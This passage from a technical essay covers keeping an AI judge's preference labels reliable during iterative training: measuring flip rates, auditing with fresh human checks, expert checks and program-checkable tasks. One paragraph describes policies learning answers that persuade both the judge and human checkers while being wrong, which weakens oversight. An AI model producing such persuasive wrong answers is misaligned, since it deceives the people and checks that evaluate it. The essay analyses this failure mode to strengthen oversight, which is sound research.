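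A direct test would have a small judge label a strong policy's answers over several rounds. The developer would train two policies, measuring the flip rate only once for the first and in every round for the second. People would then compare both with a third policy trained only on the human labels.

### Checking the current policy's answers

A practical way to update a stale correction is to have people check a fresh random sample of the current policy's comparisons before each round. A large change is easy to detect. If the original 600 checks gave a flip rate of 22% and the true rate is now 40%, 100 fresh checks would show a clear difference more than nine times out of ten. Detecting a rise to only 28% with 80% power would take about 1,200 fresh checks.

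Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar audit for evaluation. For each new policy, they collect a few trusted labels and test whether the calibrated judge's average error is still zero. Their calibration passed for three of the four new policies but was off by 0.31 for the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful. If the audit fails, the developer recalibrates or stops reporting absolute scores for that policy. A pass does not rule out an average error too small to detect with that many labels.

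Fresh checks may also show that the judge is no longer worth using. At a flip rate of 40%, if people and the judge each split their preferences evenly between the two responses, even unlimited AI labels make 600 human labels only as informative as about 625. It then makes sense to retrain the judge on the new answers, as Singh and colleagues did, or to use a stronger one.

Shorter rounds and a stronger penalty also help, because the policy then moves less between checks, but they require more human work for each unit of improvement. Four rounds with 600 checks each take 2,400 human labels, which may be enough to be as useful for training as the AI labels.

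### When people can't tell which answer is better

Fresh checks help only if the checkers can recognise the better answer. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

Measured disagreement can rise either because the judge has become worse or because the task has become too hard for the checkers. If the judge's true flip rate stays at 22% but the checkers start to choose the wrong answer at random 32% of the time, they disagree with the judge on 40% of comparisons. The developer would conclude that the judge had become worse and raise the rate in rDPO to 40%. The learned lead would then grow without limit, as the first table shows.

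Having two people check each comparison gives some warning of checker error, because checkers who err independently 32% of the time agree on only 56% of comparisons. But they will also agree when a confident, wrong answer persuades them both. If that answer also persuades the judge, the measured flip rate falls while the true one rises, and the correction becomes weakest where the policy most needs it. Training can make this more likely, because an answer written to convince the judge may convince people too.

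Experts with enough time and tools can check some answers that ordinary checkers can't, but if each check takes an hour and costs $100, 600 checks cost $60,000. The developer can reduce the cost by applying prediction-powered inference with ordinary checkers in place of the judge and experts in place of the ordinary checkers. Suppose ordinary checkers label 600 random comparisons, experts label a random 100 of them, and the two groups agree 90% of the time. If both groups choose each side equally often, the combined labels estimate a preference rate about as precisely as 214 expert labels would. The method works only as long as the experts can tell which answer is better.

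Models can also help people check answers. Burns and colleagues mention research in which models criticise other models' answers or split a problem into simpler parts. But a critic with the same blind spots as the judge would leave their shared mistakes uncorrected.

For some tasks, a program can replace human judgement by comparing a mathematical result with a known answer or running tests on code. The developer can then measure the judge's flip rate on thousands of fresh comparisons after every round. Such checks let Singh and colleagues label solutions from models of any strength. But a right final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and tests can miss errors in code. Singh and colleagues also paired a right solution with a wrong one in every comparison, so their results don't show how a judge chooses between two correct answers when one is clearer or more honest about its limits.

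Where a program can check the answers, the developer can train on the program's results and may not need the judge. The developer can also use these checkable tasks as an early warning for other tasks. If the judge's flip rate on mathematics rises from round to round, the developer has reason to recheck the judge's labels on open-ended questions. A stable rate on mathematics is weaker evidence that those labels are still reliable, since the shelf-life results for mathematics and MMLU-Pro already differ.
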